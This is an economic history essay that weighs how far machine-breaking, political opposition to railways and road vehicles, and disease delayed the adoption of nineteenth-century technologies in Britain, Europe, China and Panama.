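There is less evidence that resistance delayed the power loom. Lancashire and Cheshire crowds attacked steam-powered weaving mills in 1812, and in April 1826 they broke about 1,000 power looms in three days around Accrington and Blackburn. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and 55,000 in 1829, so the rioters destroyed only a few per cent of them while the total was growing rapidly. Merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, had also passed resolutions against power looms some years before the riots. Individual mill owners may have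 waited a year or two before replacing their looms, but adoption across the industry hardly slowed.

Resistance lasted longest in woollen cloth finishing. Skilled men, called shearmen in Wiltshire and croppers in Yorkshire, raised the loose fibres on the surface and cut them level with heavy shears. The gig mill mechanized the raising, and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. When two clothiers in Warminster introduced gig mills in April 1802, their workers went on strike, and shearmen at other mills joined them. Over the following months, opponents burned barns, hayricks and mills, cut down a clothier's trees, and sent threatening letters. John Jones, who owned a new six-storey factory at Staverton, responded by requesting troops and installing shearing frames. Attackers broke his windows, but armed guards saved his machines.

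Most other clothiers gave way. Griffin writes that clothiers other than the keenest innovators did not adopt either machine for several years. Hobsbawm cites petitioners who complained in 1816 that Trowbridge had had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war with France but that their number was now rising every day. The 1802 campaign could therefore explain a delay of at most 14 years in that town.

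Two facts suggest that the campaign caused much of the delay in adopting the machines. The machines were available, since some Wiltshire clothiers already used them. Labour costs don't explain the timing, because the machines spread after the war, when returning soldiers were making labour cheaper. But British exporters lost much of their American market from 1809, which gave clothiers who could not sell their cloth little reason to buy machines to finish it.

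Resistance may have delayed the gig mill for longer. A crowd destroyed one at Horningsham, in the same district, in 1767, 49 years before the Trowbridge petition. But several clothiers installed gig mills in the 1790s, and it is unclear how many others wanted one in the decades between. A durable delay is possible, but the evidence for it is thin.

### Wiltshire and Yorkshire

Workers in the West of England generally resisted machines more than those in Yorkshire did. Adrian Randall, as summarized by Griffin, argues that this was because the same machine affected workers differently in the two regions. His example is the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning. In Yorkshire, scribbling was one of several jobs that a journeyman did in a small clothier's workshop, so the engine replaced only part of his work. In the west, wealthy clothiers employed specialist scribblers, and the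 engine eliminated their entire job. Yorkshire workers opposed it briefly in the mid-1780s and then accepted it. In the west, a manufacturer who tried one in Bradford-on-Avon in 1791 met fierce opposition, as did others elsewhere in Wiltshire and Somerset.

This explanation works less well for cloth finishing, which was a specialist's job in Yorkshire too. The croppers there fought the shearing frame as hard as the Wiltshire shearmen had, but ten years later. They started attacking frames around Huddersfield in February 1812. By April they had destroyed most frames outside the largest mills in the affected districts or scared the owners into idling them. They then attacked the large mills. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury, but at Rawfolds on 12 April soldiers and the owner, William Cartwright, drove off the attackers and killed two of them. Some croppers later murdered another mill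 owner, William Horsfall.

Yorkshire's large mills were hard to attack because a few guards could protect many machines. In Griffin's account, organized machine-breaking in the clothing trades ended because the authorities repressed it brutally and because direct action could not stop factories that were already heavily mechanized. The Wiltshire shearmen had acted earlier, when most clothiers could still do without the machines.

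A district that kept machines out also had to compete with those that let them in. According to Hobsbawm, fear of the weavers supposedly stopped manufacturers from introducing machines in Norwich. But Norwich could not shut out goods from Leeds the way a German prince could shut out Swiss ribbons at his frontier. By 1816, Yorkshire producers with more capital and machinery had put much of the woollen industry of Essex and East Anglia out of work.

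### Soldiers, hanging and repeal

British governments had not always sided with employers. When West of England weavers rioted over pay in 1726–27, ministers regretted that the clothiers had provoked the weavers by having rioters arrested. Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. By the 1790s the Home Office was treating similar riots as sedition. Hobsbawm attributed the change to the growing political influence of manufacturers.

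Parliament then repealed the laws workers had been appealing to. In 1809 it repealed a sixteenth-century statute that stopped woollen employers from hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. A petition against this and other grievances supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. In 1814 Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules for other trades and ended local officials' power to set wages. In Mokyr's terms, Parliament was leaving more of the choice of techniques to the market.

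The government also used force. It sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, and it built 155 barracks in industrial districts between 1792 and 1815. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, where the maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The new penalty did not stop the Midlands attacks at once, and in Nottinghamshire no one informed on a Luddite. Troops had a clearer effect where they could guard a known target, such as the mill at Rawfolds.

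### France after 1789

French crowds attacked machines during the first months of the Revolution, when the government could not protect the owners. In July 1789, after days of food riots in Rouen, several hundred people crossed the Seine to the industrial suburb of Saint-Sever and destroyed hundreds of spinning jennies and carding machines. They also burned a French copy of Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine. The city militia killed five rioters. Crowds returned several times before the end of October and destroyed hundreds more jennies. In Saint-Étienne, rioters smashed machines for weaving and metal-stamping, and the frightened town authorities sent home the foreign workers who had brought the new methods.

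Horn argues that these attacks succeeded where the Luddites failed. Manufacturers no longer trusted the state to protect them from their workers, and the Terror of 1793–94 made them even less willing to take risks. As a result, he writes, France largely postponed mechanization and the factory system until the Consulate, the government that Napoleon set up in 1799. He gives the argument more space in *The Path Not Taken*, his book on French industrial policy.

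The timing partly supports Horn. French firms had been building English-style textile machines at record rates just before 1789, so something interrupted the trend. But French industry had been in recession since a 1786 trade treaty exposed it to British competition, and after 1789 manufacturers faced inflation, the collapse of credit and, from 1792, almost continuous war. Any of these could have stopped a mill owner from buying machines. Horn himself lists a lack of economic opportunities for new machinery among the possible reasons why machine-breaking ceased after 1791. If manufacturers saw no profit in machines during the 1790s, they would not have bought them even without fear of their workers.

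Another objection is that many of the rioters were probably protesting about the price of bread or politics rather than the machines. Of the 182 people arrested for machine-breaking that summer, fewer than 30% worked in textiles, and farm labourers were the largest occupational group. This weakens the idea that French workers rejected the machines, but it matters less for Horn's argument about delay, because an owner who had watched a crowd burn his neighbour's jennies would hesitate to buy his own, whatever the crowd's motives.

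The Consulate began ten years after the riots, so resistance could explain a delay of up to about ten years in France. The attacks on machines coincided with the breakdown of the state, so the share of that delay due to resistance is unknown.

### The Swing riots

The largest attacks on machines took place on English farms. Labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating the crop with a flail in a barn to loosen the grain from its husk. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810, as it became cheaper and more reliable. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Farmers often had women and boys feed the machines, at lower pay.

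Labourers in Suffolk, Essex and Norfolk broke threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822. On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men destroyed one at Wingmore in Kent. They and their allies had asked local farmers to stop using the machines, and they attacked those who refused. Magistrates took four weeks to meet about the attacks, and the first men convicted received four days in jail, although the law allowed seven years' transportation. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a sign that the men had been in the right. Threatening letters signed "Swing" began to appear, and in November the riots spread across southern England. Many crowds also demanded higher wages, more poor relief and lower tithes, the church's tax on farm produce.

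Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 1,475 incidents in the Swing riots in their book *Captain Swing* (1969). Randall (2009), in a retrospect on the book also titled *Captain Swing*, reports that local historians later raised the total to 3,283, including 539 cases of breaking threshing machines. He warns that such counts can mislead, because the surviving records are deficient and a single riot could start as a wage meeting and end in wrecking. The courts heard nearly 2,000 cases. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500.

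Many farmers did little to defend their machines. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that where crowds had not come, farmers put their machines outside to be destroyed. Small farmers had reason to dislike the machines, which were expensive and gave large farms an advantage. Some magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property.

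### Machines as a cause of the riots

Poverty, bad harvests and the loss of common land also drove people to riot in 1830, so it is unclear how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested this in *Rage against the Machines*, using data on 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They located threshing machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, mostly for the sale or lease of farms that had one, and from official surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

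That comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, and some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines as a result, for a reason unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were.

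The calculation has two steps. The first estimates how the share of heavy soil in a parish *p* changed the number of recorded machines, and the second how it changed the number of riots, with controls for population, occupations and location:

$$\text{Machines}_p=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\,\text{Heavy}_p+\text{controls}$$

$$\text{Riots}_p=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\,\text{Heavy}_p+\text{controls}$$

Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil lowered the number of machines by 0.034 per parish and the number of riots by 0.218. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is the ratio of the two:

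$$\frac{\gamma_1}{\alpha_1}=\frac{-0.218}{-0.034}\approx 6.4$$

An ordinary regression gives less than 0.4 riots per machine. The gap is so large partly because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements for one in only 36 of them (11%). If the data captured about 11% of all machines, each recorded machine represents about nine, and the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine. That is still more than double the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

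The result depends on soil having affected unrest only through the machines. Wheat farms might have left more people idle in winter even without them. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil did not predict poor relief, population density or riots before 1830, but they recorded only 0.07 earlier riots per parish over seven decades, too few to detect any but a strong link. The association between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers had fewer other jobs within reach. The machines very probably caused riots, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

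### Threshing after 1830

To show that riots delayed mechanization, one has to estimate their effect on the later adoption of machines. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier working paper (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas the riots affected.

This claim is much less secure than the finding that machines caused riots. Soil can't serve as an instrument here, because it affected how many threshing machines farmers bought after 1830 as well as before. Most riotous districts were also poor farming areas in the south and east, while British invention was increasingly concentrated in industrial towns, so patenting in the riotous districts might have fallen behind anyway. Newspaper advertisements, the main source for machines before the riots, would be a doubtful measure of adoption afterwards, since farmers who feared arson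 had good reason not to reveal that they owned a machine. Machine-makers may also have moved their business to quiet districts, which would exaggerate the gap.

Caprettini and Voth dropped the claim from the published article. Its abstract leaves out the sentence about later adoption and patenting, and they discuss only the causes of the riots in the results and conclusion. The main tables in their December 2019 draft also contain no estimate for the years after the riots. They may have cut the claim for space, because the journal publishes only short papers, so the omission doesn't prove that the claim was wrong.

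Even if the riots slowed adoption for decades, they may have delayed it by much less time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district ended up with 20% fewer machines than it would have had without the riots. If the number of machines would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, the district would be less than five years behind. It would be 20 years behind only if growth had been about 1.1% a year.

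Hobsbawm made the stronger claim that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He and Rudé repeated it in their book and called the farm labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. But Hobsbawm admitted that he could not tell how much of this was due to the labourers and how much to farmers who had never much liked the machines.

Cheap labour gave farmers a reason not to replace broken threshing machines. The southern counties had more labourers than winter work, and parishes supported the unemployed from a local tax that farmers helped to pay. A farmer who saved wages by using a machine could lose part of the saving through higher taxes. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, wrote in 1831 that threshing machines were unprofitable and that farmers did better to employ men who would otherwise be idle.

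The riots explain why so many threshing machines disappeared in the winter of 1830. Cheap labour can't, because labour had been cheap since the end of the war in 1815 and farmers had still bought machines through the 1820s. Cheap labour does help to explain why farmers were slow to buy new machines after the riots. Fear also played a part, since Griffin finds that many farmers who tried to repair or replace their machines became targets of arson in the following months and years.

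According to Griffin, threshing machines returned to general use in many districts at the start of the 1840s. The riots could therefore explain a delay of at most about ten years there, and cheap labour probably accounts for some of that. Arable districts in northern England saw few attacks, so farmers there could keep using the machines, and manufacturers could keep improving them, while southern labourers went back to the flail.

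## Political opposition to railways and road steam vehicles, 1825–1900

Opponents of railways could use the law, whereas English farm labourers could keep out threshing machines only by breaking them or frightening their owners. A long railway crossed hundreds of properties, and the company needed a parliament or a monarch to make all the owners sell. Opponents could stop the line by persuading that authority to refuse.

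Most delays from political opposition to railways were short. Opposition held up the first British lines by a year or two, and the first major lines in the Austrian Empire, Russia and the Papal States by about seven years at most. The delay could have been durable only in China, where the government kept out nearly all railways until Japan defeated it in 1895. British law also restricted steam carriages and, later, motor cars.

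### British landowners and canal companies

Parliament rejected the first bill for the Stockton and Darlington Railway in 1819, after the Earl of Darlington objected that the route would disturb his fox coverts. It passed a revised bill in 1821, and the line opened in 1825 as the first public railway to use steam locomotives.

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway faced richer opponents. The trustees of the Bridgewater Canal, which carried much of the trade between the two towns, fought its bill in 1825 together with the Earls of Derby and Sefton, whose land lay on the route. Gamekeepers had chased surveyors off the estates, so the engineer George Stephenson relied on faulty measurements, and the opponents' lawyers exposed the errors in committee. The promoters withdrew the bill, hired new engineers who moved the route, and sold 1,000 shares, about a fifth of the total, to the Marquess of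 Stafford, who received the canal's profits. Parliament passed a second bill in 1826.

Later companies also overcame opposition by paying landowners more. The House of Lords rejected the London and Birmingham Railway's bill in 1832 and accepted it in 1833, after the company had reportedly tripled its budget for land. Landowners therefore did more to raise the cost of British railways than to delay them. In 1840 Britain had about 2,400 km of railway and the United States about 4,500 km, but Britain's network was far denser because the country was much smaller.

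### The Habsburg and Russian courts

The Austrian emperor Francis I is the standard example of a ruler who feared railways. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) quotes a historian's report that he refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a history of the Habsburg railways, adds that he rejected the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application as a danger to absolutism. Postal workers feared for their jobs, and the police expected trouble keeping track of travellers.

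Francis did license at least one railway, a horse-drawn line from Budweis in Bohemia to the Danube, in September 1824, according to *Second Railway in Continental Europe*. Klein's *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich* dates plans for a long steam line to 1829, when Franz Riepl, a professor in Vienna, drew one up. Francis died in 1835, his successor Ferdinand I licensed Rothschild's line in 1836, and its first section opened in 1837. Francis's refusal could therefore have delayed the line by at most seven years. The delay was probably nearer two years, since the first steam railway in the German states, a 6 km line in Bavaria, opened only in 1835.

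Acemoglu and Robinson write that the Austrian government kept to the same policies until the revolution of 1848. But Rothschild's line reached Brno in 1839, and the state began its own railway programme in 1841. The empire still had about 1,600 km of railway in 1850, compared with 5,900 km in the German states. ERIH's *On the Industrial History of Austria* gives mountains and the lack of a first-class port as other reasons for Austria's slow industrialization.

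The revolution may have mattered more for other uses of steam. Cvrcek combined data on the location of steam engines between 1841 and 1863 with data on how freely information circulated, and concluded that the reforms after 1848 helped the engines spread. He argued against a consensus that the revolution had no visible effect on the economy.

In Russia, Franz Anton von Gerstner, the engineer who had begun the Budweis line, proposed a railway network to Nicholas I in 1835. The finance minister, Egor Kankrin, thought it would waste capital and encourage needless travel. Nicholas allowed a short line from St Petersburg to his palace at Tsarskoye Selo, which opened in 1837. In 1842 he overruled most of his ministers and ordered a line to Moscow, which opened in 1851.

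Russia built at least three railway lines under Nicholas I, counting the one from Warsaw to the Austrian border, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one. Together the lines came to only about 1,000 km by 1855, when the German states had nearly 8,000 km. Defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 convinced the next tsar, Alexander II, that Russia needed railways to defend itself, and in 1857 he licensed a company to build a national network.

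Opposition could thus explain up to seven years' delay to the Moscow line and up to 22 years' delay to the network. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because Russia had few private investors and the Moscow line strained the treasury. Even with the tsar's full support, the country had only about 3,800 km of railway in 1865, and rapid growth came later in that decade.

### The Papal States

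Pope Gregory XVI, who ruled central Italy from 1831 to 1846, refused to allow railways in his territory. According to a popular story, he called the railway (*chemin de fer* in French) a road to hell (*chemin d'enfer*). He also had more practical worries, since revolts had broken out in his cities in the first weeks of his reign and Austrian troops had put them down.

The neighbouring Kingdom of Naples opened Italy's first railway in 1839. Pope Gregory XVI died in June 1846, and within months his successor, Pius IX, approved several lines. If the Papal States could have started when Naples did, Gregory's ban on railways delayed them by seven years. The first line, from Rome to Frascati, took another ten years to open, partly because of the revolution of 1848–49 and a shortage of money.

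The ban had no visible long-term effect on the length of the network. In 1859 the Papal States and the Kingdom of Naples each had about 100 km of railway, although Naples had started 17 years earlier. Piedmont, whose government borrowed heavily to build railways, had about 850 km, although it opened its first line only in 1848.

### Qing China

Chinese officials debated railways in 1866–67 and decided against them. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* (Pong, 1973) lists the government's usual objections: railways would help foreign armies advance, disturb the *feng shui* of the landscape, and take work from ordinary people, and both officials and peasants disliked them. Pong thought these objections deserved to be taken seriously, though historians had long treated them as excuses.

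In the best-known episode, the British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. acquired land for what it presented as a road from Shanghai to Woosung, then laid a nine-mile light railway on it without permission. A Chinese official later told a British diplomat that the government would have refused if the firm had applied. The line opened in the summer of 1876 and drew crowds of Chinese passengers, many of them on excursions. The company said that half of its shareholders were Chinese.

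The government bought the Woosung railway and closed it in October 1877. Shen Baozhen, the governor-general who ordered it dismantled, had a mechanized tramway at his coal mines in Taiwan. He also approved a plan to rebuild the line on the island, so he was not against railways as such. The plan never received funding, and the rails rusted there. Wang (2015), in *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway*, therefore blames the government's inability to raise funds for large projects.

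Reformist provincial officials in China wanted railways, but a chapter in Dinhobl's *Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004) describes the court in Beijing as hostile until the 1890s. A coal line opened near Tangshan in 1881, and in 1889 the court accepted in principle a trunk line from Beijing to Hankou but did not build it. In the mid-1890s China had roughly 400 km of railway, while India had about 30,000. India's first line dated from 1853, according to Statistics Canada's *Statistical Year-Book*. The colonial government there had guaranteed British investors a return.

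China's defeat by Japan in 1895 ended effective political resistance to railways. It discredited the officials who had opposed them, and foreign powers then demanded the right to build their own lines. By 1911 China had about 9,000 km of railway, much of it foreign-owned or built with foreign loans.

The size of China's delay depends on whether railways are measured by total length or by density. According to *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005), China had 829 km of railway by 1899, a length Japan had reached only ten years earlier. But China was about 25 times as large. To match Japan's density of ten years earlier, it would have needed more than 20,000 km, which it did not have until the 1930s. The density comparison overstates the gap, however, because much of western China was nearly empty.

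Twenty-nine years passed between the debate of 1866 and the defeat of 1895. Friction could explain more than nine of them, since the government was poor and recovering from civil war, and opposition would then account for less than 20. But foreign firms were eager to finance railways, and Chinese officials turned them away because they feared losing control of the country. The delay was probably durable if refusing foreign money counts as resistance, but probably not if it counts as a shortage of capital.

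| Place | Plan or nearest example | Permission | Comparison | Longest delay opposition could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Liverpool–Manchester) | 1825 | 1826 | United States, first steam lines 1830 | 1 year |
| Austrian Empire | 1829 | 1836 | Bavaria, 1835 | 7 years |
| Russia (St Petersburg–Moscow) | 1835 | 1842 | Bavaria, 1835 | 7 years |
| Papal States | 1839 | 1846 | Naples, 1839 | 7 years |
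| China | 1866 | 1895 | India, 1853; Japan, 1872 | 29 years |

None of these governments delayed the frontier. British and American engineers kept improving locomotives, and late adopters bought the improved versions.

### Rulers who fear replacement

Some rulers did not welcome railways, even though a richer country would have given them more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that new technology can make a ruler easier to overthrow, by enriching rival groups or gathering workers in cities, and that nobody can credibly promise to compensate him after he has lost power. They call this the political replacement effect.

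In their model, a new technology multiplies output by *g*. The ruler decides whether to allow it, and the citizens then decide whether to keep him. His advantage over challengers is μ, which is close to zero when political competition is strong. The advantage counts for more while nothing changes, by a factor γ greater than 1, because innovation causes upheaval. His chances of keeping power are

$$p_{\text{allow}}=\tfrac12+\mu \qquad\qquad p_{\text{block}}=\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(g-1)$$

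with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The last term is there because a challenger would introduce the technology, so citizens have a reason to remove a ruler who blocks it. A ruler who allows it also has a larger economy to tax. In the basic version he therefore blocks only if *p*<sub>block</sub> is greater than *g* times *p*<sub>allow</sub>.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 1.1 and γ is 3:

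| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of survival if he allows it | Chance if he blocks it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 0 | 50% | 40% | Allow |
| Some advantage, but insecure | 0.2 | 70% | 100% | Block |
| Secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Allow |

A ruler blocks the technology only when facing moderate political competition. A ruler facing strong competition would lose support by blocking it, and a secure ruler has nothing to fear from it. Blocking is more likely when power brings large incomes from land, and less likely when there is a foreign threat, since a backward country is easier to invade.

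Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group can accept an economic loss if it keeps the power to claim a share of the gains. Britain fits this account well. Landed families controlled Parliament and expected to keep control, and their objections to railways were about money. The Marquess of Stafford roughly followed this pattern. Francis I and Gregory XVI also fit the account, since both feared revolution.

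Other cases fit the model less well. Austria licensed a steam railway the year after Francis died, under the same chief minister, Metternich, and with the monarchy no more secure than before. In the model, a ruler's choice depends on his political position, but here a change of ruler was enough to change the policy. In Germany, Acemoglu and Robinson date the elite's support for industry to an alliance with industrialists in the 1850s, but by then the German states had built one of Europe's largest railway networks.

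China is the hardest case for the model, which predicts that a foreign threat will push a government towards railways, as it did Alexander II and the Japanese government. For thirty years the threat pushed the Qing court away from railways, because officials thought that a railway would carry an invader inland. The court turned to railways in response to the threat only after China had lost a war.

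Shchukin (2026), in *The Political Economy of Industrialization*, turns the argument around and proposes that landowning rulers built railways in order to stay in power. In his model, a capitalist considers overthrowing the landowner. With probability *q* the revolution ends in a workers' government that takes his capital, which earns him *r*. Otherwise he gains office, worth *m*. He revolts only if

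$$(1-q)\,m>q\,r$$

Railways raise *r*, so a landowner who builds enough of them gives the capitalist too much to lose. This could explain why Prussia's aristocratic government encouraged railways. But both theories are fitted to countries whose history was already known, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their own reading of the cases speculative.

A shortage of capital is the main rival explanation. It can't explain why Francis refused Rothschild, who had plenty of capital, but it explains much of what happened in Russia after 1842 and in the Papal States after 1846.

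### Lobbying by producers of the older technology

Railways also had commercial opponents. In China, these included the owners of river junks and the officials who profited from shipping tax rice by canal. Comin and Hobijn tried to measure the effect of such groups, using data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over 215 years.

Nobody has records of how hard each industry lobbied, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it, reasoning that lobbying should be worthwhile only when the new technology is not much better than the old one. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and no courier could have won enough protection to compete. Steamships in 1893, by contrast, were only about 20% faster than the best sailing ships. Freight trains were two or three times as fast as canal boats, so Comin and Hobijn treated trains as having a close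 competitor only in countries with usable waterways.

Lobbying should also work better under some political systems than others. If lobbies matter, a system that makes legislators easy to influence should slow technologies with a close competitor more than those without one. In simplified form, the regression is

$$y_{ict}=D_{it}+\beta_1X_{ct}+\beta_2R_{ct}+\beta_3(I_i\times R_{ct})+\varepsilon_{ict}$$

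where *y* is the use of technology *i* in country *c* at time *t*. *D* removes the normal course of each technology's spread, *X* covers income, schooling and electricity, and *R* describes the political system. *I* is 1 for technologies with a close competitor and 0 for the rest, so β<sub>3</sub> captures the extra effect that Comin and Hobijn attribute to lobbying.

They found that military rule and a more independent legislature slowed technologies with a close competitor more than other technologies, while democracy and effective courts helped them more. In their account, an independent legislature has this effect because no higher authority can stop it from selling protection. They estimate that these effects together explain about half of the variation in how widely countries used the technologies with competitors.

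The effect is large, but it does not translate into years of delay. It also depends on the assumption that only lobbying makes politics matter more for one group of technologies than for the other. When Comin and Hobijn controlled for all fixed differences between countries, only the result for the legislature held up. The estimates for democracy and military rule fell by about half and, in their main classification, lost statistical significance.

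Their historical examples are open to other readings too. They blame lobbying under Japan's military government for the country losing ground to France in telephones after the early 1930s, a gap that closed only in 1960. But wartime bombing also destroyed many Japanese telephones. In China, fear of foreign armies influenced policy more than junk owners did. Britain built railways first, even though it had some of the best-organized canal companies in the world.

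### Steam and motor vehicles on British roads

Steam carriages ran on existing roads, so their opponents used tolls against them. In 1831 Sir Charles Dance ran a steam coach service between Cheltenham and Gloucester with carriages designed by Goldsworthy Gurney. It lasted about four months, until someone heaped stones across the road and an axle broke. Meanwhile, turnpike trusts, the local bodies that maintained main roads, were obtaining the power to charge steam carriages far more than horse-drawn ones. On the road from Liverpool to Prescot, the toll was 48 shillings for a steam carriage and 4 for a loaded stagecoach. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1831 that steam carriages were safe and practical and recommended fair tolls, but Parliament did not impose them.

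The Locomotive Act of 1861 set a standard scale of tolls, which helped the owners of heavy steam engines. It also limited the engines to 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns. The 1865 Act cut these limits to 4 and 2, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front.

Many people supported these laws because they worried about frightened horses and damaged roads, not because they wanted to protect a rival business. Mokyr observes that societies almost always leave less of a technological decision to the market when they are uncertain about public safety.

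The experience of other countries suggests that British tolls did not delay the development of steam carriages by much, even though Britain had the world's leading builders. France had no red-flag law, yet Amédée Bollée, who built successful steam carriages there from 1873, sold only a few dozen. American engineers did not create a large market for them before the 1890s either. Boilers were heavy and needed constant attention, roads were poor, and railways took most of the long-distance traffic. Walter Hancock carried more than 12,000 passengers on his London steam buses in 1836 and still could not make the business profitable.

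The law had a clearer effect on petrol cars. Karl Benz began selling them in 1888, and French firms were selling them by 1891. In January 1896 an English court fined Walter Arnold for driving through a Kent village at 8 miles an hour, four times the limit. That November, after lobbying by motorists and would-be manufacturers, a new Act exempted light vehicles from the old rules and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour. The old law could therefore explain a delay of five to eight years.

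Historians generally blame the law for part of the British car industry's late start but for little of its later weakness. S. B. Saul, a historian of the industry before 1914, put more blame on engineers who cared about a car's design but neglected ways to produce it cheaply. France made about three times as many cars as Britain in 1903. By 1913 it made only about a third more, and Britain had roughly twice as many motor vehicles per person as France.

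## Disease as an obstacle to industrial technology, 1830–1914

Disease also slowed some nineteenth-century technologies. Because nobody organized it, it is a useful comparison with the bans, riots and lobbying of the same period. Yellow fever and malaria helped defeat the French attempt to dig the Panama Canal with steam-powered machinery in the 1880s. Disease spread by the tsetse fly kept draught animals out of much of Africa for centuries, and cholera briefly slowed the spread of steam engines in France.

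### The French canal in Panama

Ferdinand de Lesseps, the diplomat who had led the Suez Canal project, wanted to cut a sea-level canal through Panama, without locks. At a congress in Paris in May 1879, the engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay proposed damming the rivers to make a lake about 80 feet up and lifting ships to it through locks, which would have needed much less digging. The congress backed de Lesseps by 74 votes to 8. Only 19 of the 74 were engineers, according to the Panama Canal Authority's *The French Canal Construction*, and only one of those had been to Central America. A technical commission then spent a few weeks in Panama and estimated that the work would take about eight years.

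Work on the Panama Canal began in 1881, and the first employee died of yellow fever that June. De Lesseps had not faced yellow fever at Suez, where the route ran through dry desert. Nobody yet knew how it spread. Hospital staff stood the legs of beds in pans of water to keep insects off the patients, and mosquitoes bred in the pans. So many people caught fever in hospital that the sick stayed away, and many deaths went unrecorded.

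Estimates of deaths during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal are rough. Linda Hall Library's *French Attempt* gives 20,000, and The Tico Times' *Why France Failed to Build the Panama Canal in the 1800s* (2026) gives about 22,000. Records for 1884 show about 70 deaths per 1,000 employees, but William Gorgas, an American army doctor who later studied the company's data, put the rate at the height of the work at 250 per 1,000. A medical history, *Analysis of the causes of spawning of large-scale, severe malarial epidemics*, reports that 20–28% of the workforce died between 1881 and 1888. Deaths with clear signs of malaria or yellow fever came to only 4%.

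Disease also killed people whom the company could not easily replace. Jules Dingler, the director general, lost his daughter, son and wife to yellow fever and went home in 1885. Léon Boyer, who took over in January 1886, had died by May. The company had six directors general between 1883 and 1886.

### Fever, engineering and money

Accounts of the French failure in Panama disagree about its main cause. An EBSCO reference article calls disease the insurmountable obstacle, and Breedlove (2021), in *Special Wonders of the Canal*, also mainly blames yellow fever and malaria. The Panama Canal Authority blames de Lesseps for insisting on a sea-level canal.

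The digging record supports the Canal Authority. By July 1885 contractors had removed only about a tenth of the estimated total. At Culebra, where the canal had to cut through the continental divide, the banks slid into the channel whenever it rained, and the slides got worse as the cut got deeper. Boyer reported before he died that a sea-level canal was impossible within the time and money available, but de Lesseps did not give up the sea-level plan until October 1887. Work on a canal with locks began in January 1888 and went well, but the company failed to raise more money from the public and collapsed a year later. It had raised more than a billion francs, although the original estimate for the whole canal was 658 million.

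Disease made large projects in Panama slower and more expensive, but not impossible. *Three stepping stones leading to malaria elimination* argues that Panama's reputation for disease also kept new workers away. But the company employed 19,000 people at its peak in 1884 and kept about 15,000 at work until 1888, so it could still recruit. Another company had finished a railway across Panama in 1855 despite the same fevers.

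### Mosquitoes and Gorgas's campaign

The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay had argued since 1881 that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, and in the late 1890s the British army doctor Ronald Ross showed that they carry malaria. Many doctors still thought that yellow fever spread through patients' clothes and bedding. In 1900 a US Army commission under Walter Reed tested both explanations of yellow fever in Cuba. A review of *Mosquito Net*, Cyril Fox's history of tropical medicine, describes the experiments. Three volunteers spent twenty nights in a hut with bedding from people who had died of yellow fever, and none fell ill. The researchers then divided a hut in two and released into one half mosquitoes that had fed on patients. A third of the volunteers in that half caught the disease.

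Gorgas used this discovery to rid Havana of yellow fever within months. In June 1904, soon after the United States took over the French works, he arrived in Panama to do the same. His superiors thought the mosquito theory far-fetched and kept him short of supplies. His teams used about 120 tons of insect powder to fumigate every building in Panama City three times, but people still fell ill. Early in 1905, several deaths led about 500 American workers to flee, as Linda Hall Library's *Fighting the Fever* recounts.

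The canal commission asked President Theodore Roosevelt to replace Gorgas, but Roosevelt supported him. With 4,000 workers, Gorgas could now also screen houses, drain standing water and spread oil on the pools where mosquitoes bred. Panama City had its last case of yellow fever in November 1905, and the last case anywhere on the canal route came in May 1906.

Other diseases took longer to control. The medical historian Enrique Chaves-Carballo puts the death rate in the first half of 1906 at 17 per 1,000 among white employees and 59 per 1,000 among the others, most of them West Indian labourers. The higher rate was not far below the rate in the French records for 1884, yet the work continued. Gorgas doubted that Congress would have kept paying for the canal if thousands of Americans had died there every year. Congress kept paying while West Indians died in large numbers, so how much disease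 could delay the canal depended partly on who was dying.

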